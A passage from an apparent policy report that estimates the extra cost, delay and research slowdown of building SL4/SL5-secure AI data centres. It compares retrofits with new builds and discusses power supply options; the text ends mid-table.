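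The proposed department would have similar problems. To supervise the destruction of a system, it would have to know where every copy was, which would be possible only if the developer had controlled the weights from the beginning. To enforce the pause, it would also need reliable information on who had large numbers of advanced chips and how they were using them.

Much of this would be far cheaper than a secure gigawatt site. An owner could keep an unused model on a few encrypted drives in a vault. Inspectors who wanted to test models or remove dangerous capabilities would need some secure computing, perhaps at an internationally supervised site, but much less than a company uses to train a new model and serve millions of customers.

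The need for large secure sites would return if the pause ended and the new rules allowed training to resume. A two-year pause might be long enough for laboratories to put SL4 measures in place, going by the estimate in Harris and Harris. The September bill could allow this work, depending on its rules for construction, but the March moratorium would prevent laboratories from building new secure data centres during the pause.

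## How much security adds to the bill, and whether old buildings can be upgraded

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much more an SL4 or SL5 data centre would cost than an ordinary one of the same capacity. Adding up rough estimates for the separate parts gives an extra cost of 5% to 65% of the capital cost of a 1 GW site, with about 20% as a middle case. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how much special power and cooling equipment a secure site would need, and how much the security measures would slow the chips.

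The evidence on upgrading old buildings comes mostly from interviews. It suggests that converting a whole working campus to SL5 is impractical, but converting one hall may be possible while it is empty between two generations of chips.

### Published figures

The closest thing to a published price is in Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the think tank IFP. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". An ordinary 1 GW site costs about $40 billion, so this figure could cover one large site with almost no security premium or several small ones with a large premium.

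Harris and Harris expect a national superintelligence project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, the amount they expected the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Their estimate includes the computers and does not separate out the cost of security.

Estimates are lacking partly because the specification is unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues base the building requirements in the SL5 Standard on a subset of ICD 705, the US rules for SCIFs. Which rules apply depends on whether a laboratory wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys, or also guard against sabotage, misbehaving AI and the theft of research ideas. They also think SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. One of them, Luis Cosio, was due to present such an addition, "AI705", at a workshop NIST (2026) held in July.

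The Task Force is also still working on costs. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page describing research projects for trainees, lists cost-optimised designs and hardware procurement for SL5 construction among the open topics.

The Pentagon's pricing guide, DoD (2026), gives average costs for common types of military building. These averages include minimum protection against terrorism and the conduits for an alarm system, but not the alarm system itself, stronger protection against attack, or cybersecurity. Planners therefore have to price most of the security separately for each project.

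### What secure rooms cost

Prices for SCIFs are easier to find, though most come from companies and trade magazines that serve the people who build them:

| Source | Price per square foot |
|---|---|
| Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* | $350 to $1,000 on average |
| Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* | Frequently above $500 |
| Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) | Around $500 for large SCIFs, often over $1,000 for small or complex ones |

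RSMeans' *Data Center Construction Costs 2026* gives a national average of about $500 per square foot for new commercial construction, which is about the same as the cost of a large SCIF. But many SCIFs are offices or meeting rooms, sometimes inside existing buildings, so their prices probably leave out most of the power and cooling equipment that an AI data centre needs. The similar prices therefore don't show that security would add little to the cost of a data centre.

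The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is a better guide to the *extra* cost. It expired in 2014, but it has aged better than a list of dollar prices would have because it expresses security costs as multiples of the price of a plain office building. A planner picks factors for features such as the size of the secure area, the level of risk and the need for radio shielding, adds them up, and multiplies the sum by the office price per square foot. The planner then adds the result to the normal price of the building.

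For a secure area of more than 50,000 square feet in the United States, the factors add up as follows:

| Case | Extra construction | Security labour | Total addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk, no radio shielding | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.5 times the office price |
| Highest risk, with radio shielding | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.7 times the office price |

Radio shielding has the largest effect on construction. It has a factor of 1.00, compared with 0.30 for a room that only needs soundproofing.

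Security labour mostly means people who watch the builders to stop anyone from hiding a device in the walls. It costs about as much as the extra building work. In the Corps' example, a brigade headquarters with a 7,500-square-foot SCIF, secure construction adds $1.5 million and security labour adds $1.7 million. The model sets the level of observation at 25% for the highest risk and 9% for the lowest. If 25% means one observer for every four workers, a site with 3,000 workers, as Abilene had in July 2025, would need 750 observers.

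Plante Moran writes that everyone working on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some roles require higher clearances, which limits the choice of contractors.

If a plain building costs $500 per square foot today, the Corps' factors give an extra cost of $750 to $1,350 per square foot. The total for an AI data centre depends on how much of the site must be secure. A million square feet would allow about 280 square feet for each of the 3,557 racks in a 1 GW site, which is generous even with wide aisles and some equipment rooms. Four million square feet would cover nearly everything on a very large campus.

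| Secure floor area | At $500 extra per square foot | At $1,350 extra per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million square feet | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 4 million square feet | $2.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

These amounts may be too low because the secure construction industry is small. Bisnow cites a market report that valued the global SCIF market at $4.1 billion, with 40% of it, or about $1.6 billion, in North America. These figures are apparently annual. A single gigawatt site could take up most of a year's work for the North American industry, and builders would probably raise their prices.

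A data hall also needs far more protective equipment than an office, including power filters. According to Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, which promotes one manufacturer's products, that manufacturer's largest TEMPEST filters carry 4,800 amps and can protect a building's main supply. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage in large American buildings, a set of these filters can carry about 4 MW of three-phase power, so a 1 GW site would need around 250 sets.

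Filters also take up space and waste some power. If they wasted 1%, the extra electricity would cost about $6 million a year at Epoch AI's prices. A site that already uses all the power it can get would instead have to run about 1% fewer chips. With yearly costs of $8.5 billion, it would lose about $85 million a year.

### A completed secure site

The best-known finished example is the NSA's Utah Data Center, which opened around 2014. Press reports at the time put its construction cost at about $1.5 billion and its power supply at 65 MW, or roughly $23 million per MW excluding the computers. Electrical faults reportedly delayed the opening by about a year.

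The property company JLL's *Data Center Outlook* puts the global average cost of a data centre's building and basic systems at $7.7 million per MW in 2020, rising to $10.7 million in 2025. By that measure, Utah cost two to three times as much as an ordinary site.

Part of the difference has causes other than security. The Utah site is small by today's standards, has a lot of office and support space, and dates from a time when computers used much less power per square foot, all of which raise the cost per MW. Even so, the example shows that a special government site can cost at least twice as much as a commercial one.

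### A worked example

The figures that the chairman of Foxconn gave for a 1 GW Vera Rubin data centre, as Mujtaba reports them, show how a more expensive building affects the total. The first step is to separate the computers from everything else:

- 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each cost $32.4 billion.
- The whole site costs $47 billion.
- That leaves $14.6 billion for everything else.

These numbers probably come from Bernstein's June estimate, in which the rack price covers processors, memory, storage and networking. The remaining $14.6 billion therefore pays for land, buildings, power and cooling, the parts that a secure design changes most. As a rough check, JLL forecasts $11.3 million per MW for 2026, or $11.3 billion per GW. The two figures are close enough, given that JLL's is a global average for data centres of all kinds.

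The table shows the effect of three possible premiums on that remainder:

| Premium on everything except the racks | Extra cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| 30% | $4.4 billion | 9% |
| 100% | $14.6 billion | 31% |

With Bernstein's lower October estimate, the increases are almost the same, at 3%, 10% and 32%.

Of the three cases, the 10% premium looks low for SL5. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* uses a premium of 7–10% for liquid cooling alone, based on figures from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. Liquid cooling is a single change, though it affects every hall. An SL5 building needs shielding, filters, secure entrances, alarms, separate zones and close supervision of its builders.

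Judging by the SCIF prices, security would add $0.5 billion to $5.4 billion, which is 3–37% of the remainder. So 30% is a reasonable guess for a site where most of the floor is secure. The 100% case would be more likely if the site also needed spare power and cooling plants to survive sabotage, or custom equipment throughout.

Security has a smaller effect on yearly costs, because buildings last longer than computers. In Epoch AI's cost model, buildings and plant account for $1.6 billion of the $8.5 billion a year, so a 30% premium on them raises the yearly total by between 5% and 6%.

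The premium would probably be higher for small sites. In the Corps' model, the size factor for construction is 0.60 for a SCIF of up to 5,000 square feet and 0.30 for one of more than 50,000. A company that puts 5% of its computing in a special site would still need a full set of guards, entrances and engineering plans, so the premium per MW would be higher than for a gigawatt campus, though the total would be far lower.

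### Costs that the example leaves out

Security measures that slow the chips are expensive because they reduce the output of the whole site. To make up for a 10% slowdown, an owner needs 11% more capacity, which costs about $4.4 billion for a $40 billion site. That is about as much as the 30% premium on the building. Measured slowdowns from confidential computing range from 1.5% for well-tuned software running trained models to 10–13% for training on eight chips. A laboratory may therefore save more money by improving its encryption software than by negotiating a lower price for the building.

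Harris and Harris want the supply chain for data centre parts to be as secure as the one for fighter jets. Data centre operators told them that some parts have no supplier outside China, so at first buyers could not get trusted versions of those parts at any price. If trusted generators, turbines, transformers and backup power supplies cost twice as much as ordinary ones, they would add about $5 billion to the cost of a 1 GW site, which is more than the 30% premium.

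The computers themselves could also cost more. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to develop their own versions of critical components when they can't trust the ones on sale. A management processor is a cheap part, and a new design would cost little per server if many data centres bought it. If only a few special sites bought it, the design cost per server would be much higher. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only full control of the supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee safety, though no private company could realistically pay for that.

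The SL5 Standard requires shielded enclosures for racks, but nobody appears to have published a price for one that fits a liquid-cooled rack drawing 220 kilowatts. Every $100,000 spent per rack would add about $360 million to the cost of a 1 GW site, an increase of just under 1%.

**Staff.** Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If guards, escorts and the second person in each secure area filled 100 posts, the site would need 500 extra staff. At $200,000 each, including vetting, they would cost $100 million a year, a little over 1% of the site's yearly cost. Even several times as many would cost less than a 10% slowdown, but finding and vetting them might take years.

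### A range for the whole premium

The next table combines the main capital costs, using Bernstein's October figures for a 1 GW site. The percentages in the first two rows are assumptions. The slowdowns in the low and high cases match published measurements, and the one in the middle case is a guess between them.

| Extra cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | 10%: $1.3 billion | 30%: $3.8 billion | 100%: $12.7 billion |
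| Trusted and shielded computers | None | 5%: $1.3 billion | 15%: $4.0 billion |
| Capacity to make up for slower chips | 1.5% slower: $0.6 billion | 5% slower: $2.4 billion | 13% slower: $8.4 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Increase over $39.5 billion | 5% | 19% | 64% |

The last row of costs is what the owner has to pay for a secure site that matches the output of an ordinary one. It equals *S* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *S* is the cost of the secure site and *d* is the fraction by which its chips run slower. In the middle case, *S* is $44.7 billion and *d* is 0.05, so the owner pays $47.0 billion.

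The low case is closer to SL4, or to an existing design with better locks, filters and software. The middle case is a plausible planning figure for SL5, but it assumes that suitable chips are on sale and that trusted parts cost only a little more. The Utah example is a reason to take the high case seriously. The figure could be even higher for the first such site, because its builders would pay for mistakes that later builders could avoid.

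A special-purpose site like the one RAND proposes might avoid some of these costs because it would have fewer things to protect, although it would need custom equipment. Comer and Young list saving money among the benefits for executives of their approach. Detailed designs for such a site could soon provide the first real prices.

### Why SL5 may need new buildings

The strongest evidence against upgrading comes from Harris and Harris. They interviewed the specialists who thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and also learned of several teams that were studying whether an existing data centre could reach this level. The teams' preliminary conclusion was that it "isn't doable".

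The main technical obstacle to upgrading an old building is its layout. Protection against leaking signals requires distance as well as shielding, since signals weaken as they travel. Harris and Harris write that designers have to separate the servers from the inner and outer walls, which requires a "fully redesigned campus footprint". An owner can't easily add that space to a hall full of racks.

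Shielding is also difficult to install around existing equipment. A radio shield has to enclose the whole room, including the floor, which in a working data hall carries pipes, power lines, and racks that weigh more than a tonne each. Workers would have to clear the hall, install the shield, and bring every pipe and cable back in through a protected opening.

If an owner cleared and closed the halls of a 1 GW site one at a time, for six months each, the lost use would be worth about $4.3 billion, or half of the site's yearly cost.

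A spy service may also have hidden devices in the structure or electrical equipment of an existing building during its construction, and no later work can fully remove that risk. The SCIF rules call for security staff to watch construction, but thousands of ordinary workers have already built today's AI data centres. Inspectors can search for the devices, but searching a finished building is much harder than watching people build it.

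### What an owner can add later

Some of the most useful improvements are cheap and don't require a new building. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre they had visited. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and Harris and Harris estimated that fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

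Owners of ordinary SCIFs are also adding radio shielding to existing rooms. US intelligence officials planned to update ICD 705 in 2025, for the first time since 2010, to require more protection against radio leaks. Contractors generally have four to five years to comply, according to Area Development. Bisnow says the work is an expensive and comprehensive upgrade for many existing SCIFs and can involve lining rooms with foil that blocks radio signals. The US government evidently thinks owners can upgrade secure rooms, though most of these rooms are far smaller than a data hall and produce far less heat.

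Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* explains that a prefabricated data centre can become a SCIF, but only with extensive changes to almost every part of the structure. Armag sells secure buildings, so it has reason both to be optimistic about conversion and to stress how much work it takes. Unlike a building with hundreds of racks, a modular unit is small enough to empty, take apart and rebuild.

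The table shows which features an owner could probably add to an existing AI data centre:

| Feature | Could an owner add it later? |
|---|---|
| Barriers against cheap sabotage | Yes, often while the site is running |
| Guards, entrances and staff vetting | Yes |
| A cap on outgoing data | Yes, though the network may need a new layout |
| Power filters | Yes, if there is enough space |
| Security features in chips | Only by replacing the chips |
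| Radio shielding around a hall | Probably only while the hall is empty |
| Distance between servers and walls | Only by giving up floor space or extending the building |
| Supervision of the original builders | No |
| A remote location | No |

The best time to upgrade an old building's security is when the owner replaces the computers, because the owner would have to remove the old racks and rework much of the power and cooling system anyway. The new racks may also leave more room for security, since the same power supply runs about 40% fewer Rubin racks than GB200 racks. The free space could hold shielded enclosures or keep the servers away from the walls.

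This plan depends on chips that do not exist yet. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies partly on the server's main processor, but SL5 needs the AI chip to protect itself. New buildings need these chips too. If they arrive in 2029, for example, an old hall emptied and shielded that year could be ready at about the same time as a new building delayed by the lack of chips.

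### Upgrade or build?

For a company that is expanding, adding security to a new site it already plans to build, and leaving the old one for ordinary work, is usually cheaper than upgrading the old one. Suppose that SL5 features add $3.8 billion to a new 1 GW design, as in the middle case, and cost twice as much in an old building. The upgrade would then cost $7.6 billion, or about $12 billion if the owner also had to close working halls for six months each. IAPS's general advice is also to include security from the start.

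An upgrade makes more sense if a company needs protection before it can finish a new site, or has no other place with enough power. It could then convert one building instead of the whole campus, which would limit the loss if the conversion failed.

The interviews are not enough to show whether this would work. Harris and Harris do not name the teams that studied upgrades, or say what kind of building the teams looked at and which requirement ruled it out. The result was preliminary in April 2025, almost a year before the first version of the SL5 Standard. That standard allows secure and ordinary areas in the same building, so a company might not have to convert the whole building. The Task Force claims only that nobody can add the slowest features "on short notice", which is a weaker claim than Harris and Harris make. Even Harris and Harris recommend that the government fund some quick experimental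 upgrades.

The specialists' agreement is still some evidence, because people who have broken into secure buildings are likely to notice weaknesses that a data centre engineer would miss. But they are less likely to know what it costs to move a cooling pipe or how much space the next generation of racks will need, and judging whether an old building can be upgraded takes both kinds of knowledge.

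An engineering study would be more convincing. IFP proposes that the US Defense and Energy Departments and the government's AI standards centre assess existing government and commercial sites for conversion and work out detailed construction requirements. A company could also test the idea directly by emptying one hall, shielding it, and hiring experts to measure the signals that still get out. At the Corps' highest rate, an extra $1,350 per square foot, securing a 50,000-square-foot hall would cost about $70 million before any special cooling work. That is less than 0.2% of the price of a 1 GW site.

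## What delay and slower research cost

A one-year delay costs a 1 GW data centre about $5 billion, slightly more than the $4.4 billion that a 30% security premium on everything except the racks would add. Delay therefore costs more than the premium if security work postpones the opening by more than about ten months. It may not postpone the opening at all, because the owner can do much of the security work while waiting for power and equipment. Slower research could cost more than either the delay or the premium, but nobody appears to have measured it.

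### A model of what delay costs

The $5 billion figure comes from a financial model by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate what a 100 MW data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips is worth over its whole life. Their main assumptions are:

- Each chip earns $10 an hour at first and is in use 70% of the time. Its price falls as newer chips appear.
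- The owner replaces the chips every four years.
- The site runs for 12 years and then has a resale value of eight times its average yearly earnings.
- Capital costs 6% a year after inflation.
- The result is the average of two cases. In one the site waits for a grid connection, and in the other it runs on its own gas generators until the connection arrives.

Under these assumptions, an American site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and its lifetime value is about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value each setback would remove. The last column multiplies the losses by ten, assuming a 1 GW site behaves like ten smaller ones.

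| Setback | Loss for 100 MW, $ million | Loss for 1 GW, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | 178 | 1.8 |
| Six-month delay | 353 | 3.5 |
| One-year delay | 543 | 5.4 |
| Eighteen-month delay | 877 | 8.8 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.4 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 | 1.7 |

A year's delay costs less than a quarter of a year's revenue, because the owner mostly receives the revenue later instead of losing it. The whole project moves back a year, including the purchase of the chips. At a 6% cost of capital, money that arrives a year late loses 5.7% of its value (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06). The full model gives a loss of about 5.5%, so nearly all of the result comes from the cost of capital. At a 10% cost of capital, a company would lose about 9% of the site's value.

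Two six-month delays appear to cost more than a single one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that this is an artefact of discounting in whole years, which lowers the calculated cost of a delay if it pushes the chip purchases into the next year.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the percentage, because they depend on rental prices. A 5% rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for a fall, 30% less revenue would halve both the site's value and the cost of delay. The resale value also looks too high, because it is based on earnings that leave out the cost of replacing the chips.

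Delay costs more once the chips have arrived. By Epoch AI's figures, a finished site with 1 GW of computers incurs capital charges of about $7.8 billion a year, whether or not it is running. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think fixed delivery dates could leave more of them sitting in warehouses. A leak in the shielding discovered after the racks are in place would therefore be one of the most expensive problems at a secure site.

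A laboratory can also lose its lead if a site is late. With less computing power, it trains weaker models, which attract fewer customers and are less useful for the next round of research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this effect, but an estimate based on rental income leaves it out, so $5 billion a year is probably too low for a laboratory in a close race.

### How long security takes

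Estimates of the time needed range from one year to five. They have different starting points and targets, and none describes a company that has finished the work.

The expert who told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years also thought that the next generation of models might already need it. A laboratory that started in April 2025, when their report came out, would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

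Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, is more optimistic about SL5 and allows about 12 months to reach it from SL3 with a top-priority government effort. He drew partly on anonymous polls at security workshops, where respondents tended to think SL5 would take more than six months even with a lot of government help. But he sets a fairly narrow target, a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation from stealing the weights within two months, and he expects protection for research ideas to take longer.

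At the other extreme, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the research and development needed for SL5 at five years.

| Source | Target | Time | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert quoted by Harris and Harris | SL4 | At least 18–24 months | One unnamed specialist's judgement |
| Dean | SL5 for weights, starting from SL3 | About 12 months | Forecast within a scenario |
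| Nevo | The option of SL5 | 2–3 years | Timetable for a proposed national effort |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate it | Goal |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | SL5 | Possibly 5 years | Rough estimate |

The goals in the table are weak evidence of what is feasible. In May 2025 Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one to two years and that the field was probably about three years late. That view concerns when laboratories will need protection and doesn't show how fast anyone can build it.

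### Delay that would happen anyway

An ordinary data centre also takes a long time to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American site needs 18 months to start operating if it generates its own power, and 30 months if it waits for the grid. Past projects averaged 13 and 25 months respectively, but the researchers expect future projects to take longer. Both estimates exclude the time spent finding land and getting permits for it, and the site needs another year after it starts operating to reach full capacity.

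Security work that starts on the same day as the rest of the project delays opening only if it takes longer than the rest. If it took 24 months, a site with its own generators would open six months late, at a cost of about $3.5 billion per GW, and a site on the grid would not be delayed. If it took five years, the grid site would open two and a half years late and lose roughly $13 billion.

A company that leaves security until the building is finished can't overlap the security work with construction. If the site had to stay closed for two years of security work, the delay would cost about $11 billion. This is the best argument for settling the security features that take a long time to build at the design stage, even for an owner who doubts that SL5 will ever be necessary.

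A data centre can usually open before it is secure. The owner can serve customers or train less sensitive models there, and move the most valuable work in later. Security causes the full loss from delay only if the owner or a government refuses to let the site run until it is secure. If only one country had such a rule, construction could also move abroad. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build.

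When security does delay a data centre, chips are the most likely cause. A laboratory that does not get its security features into a chip's design in time may have to wait for the next generation of chips, however quickly it finishes the building.

### How the rules would slow research

The SL5 Standard would also slow the work inside a finished site. It is mainly meant for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more of its value from internal research than from customers, so slower research would matter more than it does now, and losing customers because of the air gap would matter less.

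Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and change something. The ban on interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves rules this out, because somebody has to test and sign each change before it runs. If a check took 30 minutes and a researcher tried ten versions a day, the checks would take five hours, although the researcher could do other work in the meantime. The ban would most affect researchers who fine-tune models, study their internal workings or fix faults in a training run.

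Every file bound for a model has to wait in the staging area while tools scan it, and people then review some or all of the files the tools flag. Suppose a laboratory brings in ten million documents and the tools flag one in a thousand. Reviewing all 10,000 flagged documents at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or about 21 weeks of one person's time. A large laboratory could manage that for a planned delivery of training data, but the wait would be more of a nuisance for a researcher who needs one new software package today. Each laboratory sets its own thresholds, and stricter ones catch more attacks but also hold up more harmless files.

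An enclave that moves data by courier can't spread ordinary training across several sites, because each delivery takes too long. This is true even though a courier who takes eight hours to deliver 2 terabytes averages about 550 megabits per second, hundreds of times faster than the 1 megabit line in the earlier example. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange their updates by courier once a day. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model.

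Working from home would end too, at least for anyone who needs the secure network. In the talk *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, Edher (2026), an infrastructure engineer at Anthropic, describes a compromise for a laboratory whose researchers work remotely. The laboratory limits the rate of outgoing data instead of using a full air gap, since legitimate traffic needs only megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, 2 terabytes would take 23 days to leave. This is much less secure than an isolated enclave, but it probably slows research very little.

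### How large the slowdown might be

No one appears to have published a percentage estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. Thiergart said that the extreme division of knowledge typical of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", but gave no data. Greenblatt writes in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, that security "can be costly in research efficiency", but gives no number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the top two levels of protection for research ideas involve major organisational trade-offs, but did not estimate the time lost. The slowdowns measured for confidential computing are in chip performance rather than researchers' work.

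If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a laboratory that falls *m* months behind needs roughly 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing to make up for it. The last column below applies that increase to a site that costs $8.5 billion a year.

| Loss of research speed | Time lost after one year | Extra computing to compensate | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
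| 10% | 1.2 months | 11% | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | 3 months | 30% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | 6 months | 68% | $5.8 billion |

Spread over the life of the building, the $4.4 billion premium comes to about $0.6 billion a year, so even a 10% slowdown would cost more than the building work. The gap also grows, and after two years at that rate the laboratory would be 2.4 months behind and need 23% more computing. These figures are probably too high for a laboratory that gets many of its ideas from published research, which it could still read.

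Slower research has to be weighed against the damage theft would do. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company starts about six months ahead of China. A 10% slowdown would use up that lead in five years, and a 25% slowdown in two. One successful theft of the weights could remove most of it at once. A laboratory that expects a serious attempt within a couple of years could therefore accept a fairly large slowdown and still be better off, if the security works. A 50% slowdown would be hard to justify this way, because it would use up the lead in a year.

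### Paying now or waiting

An owner who is unsure whether a site will ever need SL5 can pay for it at the start or wait. Waiting saves the premium if the need never comes. If it does come, the site loses time while the owner catches up. Building security in is cheaper on average if:

*p* > *P* ÷ (*n* × *D*)

Here *p* is the chance that the site will need the protection, *P* is the premium, *n* is the length of the later delay in years, and *D* is the cost of each year of delay. If the premium is $4.4 billion and each year of delay costs $5 billion, paying early makes sense when the chance is above 88% for a one-year delay, or 44% for a two-year delay. Few owners would be 88% sure, so a company that expects a short delay and considers only its own money will wait.

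Being unprepared can also harm the public. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a war, which would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. If being unprepared causes an expected harm of *H* to other people, adding *H* to the cost of the delay makes the threshold *P* ÷ (*n* × *D* + *H*). For example, a 10% chance of a theft that does $100 billion of damage gives an *H* of $10 billion.

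| Expected harm to the public if the site is unprepared | Threshold, one-year delay | Threshold, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 44% |
| $5 billion | 44% | 29% |
| $10 billion | 29% | 22% |
| $50 billion | 8% | 7% |

When the harm to the public (*H*) is large, the length of the delay hardly affects whether the protection is worthwhile. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help cause a catastrophe should want the protection even if it will probably prove unnecessary. But nobody has a reliable figure for *H*, and the result depends on it more than on anything in the Carnegie model.

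The basic sum also leaves out several things that an owner would have to consider. Each row below changes one assumption and ignores harm to the public:

| Change to the basic sum | Threshold, one-year delay | Threshold, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who waits still has to pay $4.4 billion for the upgrade later | 47% | 31% |
| The need arises in three years, so later costs count for less at 6% a year | Over 100% | 52% |
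| The secure design opens three months late | Over 100% | 62% |
| A site built for SL5 still loses six months when the owner activates it | Over 100% | 59% |

A threshold over 100% means paying early would not be worthwhile even if the owner were certain to need the protection. The first change is the most realistic, because an owner who waits still has to do the building work. An upgrade could well cost more than $4.4 billion, which would lower the thresholds further.

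Other weaknesses are harder to put into numbers. An owner who builds now has to follow a draft standard, and if the result has only an even chance of being good enough, the thresholds double. The calculation also assumes that the site closes during the upgrade. A laboratory that kept it open would avoid most of the lost revenue but leave its models exposed for longer, so counting both the full cost of closure and the full risk of theft would be wrong. The $4.4 billion excludes special chips and slower research, although a laboratory could postpone the strictest research rules until it needed them.

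A laboratory could take a less disruptive course between the two. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, recommends starting the parts of an air gap that take a long time but don't affect developers until the last step. A laboratory could lay extra network cables and leave them unused, or, with its staff's consent, record which outside websites they rely on to learn what an air gap would break. Nevo similarly argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. He proposes small government pilot sites that could take in a finished model if its developer discovered after training that it needed urgent protection.

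Spending $500 million on such preparations would pay for itself at a 10% chance of needing SL5 if it shortened a later delay from two years to one, even without counting harm to the public. These figures are guesses. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories. These could show how much time each preparation saves.

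## Power supply, location and exposure to attack

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of a frontier data centre, but it largely determines where a secure one can be built. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of power over a site's whole life costs $4.4 billion per GW, less than the $5.4 billion cost of opening a year late. An owner will therefore pay a lot for electricity that is available soon.

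The need for power can conflict with security. Former intelligence staff told Harris and Harris that data centres should be built on undeveloped land far from cities, but such land seldom has a gigawatt of spare power. The places that do are mostly old industrial sites, existing power plants and foreign countries eager for investment, and some of these are hard to defend.

### Waiting for the grid

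Time to power is the wait from the decision to build until the site has the electricity to run. To connect to the grid, a developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, the utility has to build new lines or substations first. New power plants go through a similar queue.

The wait for a grid connection depends heavily on location. An earlier RAND study found that connection requests took four to seven years in key regions such as Virginia, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The Carnegie researchers allow 30 months for a large American site on the grid, so a good location could save 18 months or more.

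*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project on defending AI infrastructure, identifies limited power as the most significant constraint on construction. It estimates that 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. Some of that capacity may never have been realistic, since developers often apply in several places for one project. Harvard's Belfer Center also finds that demand from AI is outpacing the available capacity in some parts of the country, causing companies to delay projects.

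Better rules could shorten the queues. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that reforms to the connection process could free 65 to 130 GW. One reform would let new power plants use spare connection capacity at existing sites without going through the full process. Old power plants are attractive because the lines are already there. RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* describes reusing existing assets as the most practical way to add power soon, and suggests that the Rockport Plant in Indiana could provide 4.2 GW by 2030.

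### Gas, batteries, nuclear and geothermal

A developer can avoid much of the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. In March 2025 John Ketchum, the head of the American power company NextEra, put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, three times the price in 2022. At that rate, a plant with 30% spare capacity for a 1 GW data centre would cost about $3.1 billion, or 8% of the price of a $40 billion site. The plant would be worth building if it let the data centre open about six months sooner, since a six-month delay costs $3.5 billion.

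Gas turbines are harder to get than the money to buy them. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders and reservations stretching into 2029. The government chose developers for a large AI site at Paducah, Kentucky, in July 2026, but the gas plant there will not run until 2032 at the earliest. Smaller turbines and engines are usually quicker to get, which helps explain why the Carnegie researchers allow only 18 months for a site that generates its own power. These tend to burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour, but an owner who needs power quickly can afford the extra fuel.

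Batteries are much faster to install, but they only store electricity. At an assumed price of $250 per kWh, enough batteries to supply 1 GW for four hours would cost $1 billion. A utility may agree to connect a site to the grid sooner if the operator promises to use batteries when demand peaks.

New nuclear plants take too long to build for the sites companies are planning now. The last two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and took about a decade to build. In *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, the law firm Perkins Coie says smaller reactors may do better in the near term, and notes that there are plans to reopen several closed nuclear plants for data centre customers. The firm also considers geothermal power well suited to AI because it is steady and has a light environmental footprint. But newer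 geothermal plants, which can work in more places, are still rare. As of 2025, the developer of the largest one, in Utah, planned to reach 500 MW by 2028, about half of what a gigawatt site needs.

| Source of power | Capital cost per GW | Time to build | Main weakness in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Varies with the upgrades needed | 2.5 years on average, up to 7 in Virginia | Long lines outside the owner's control |
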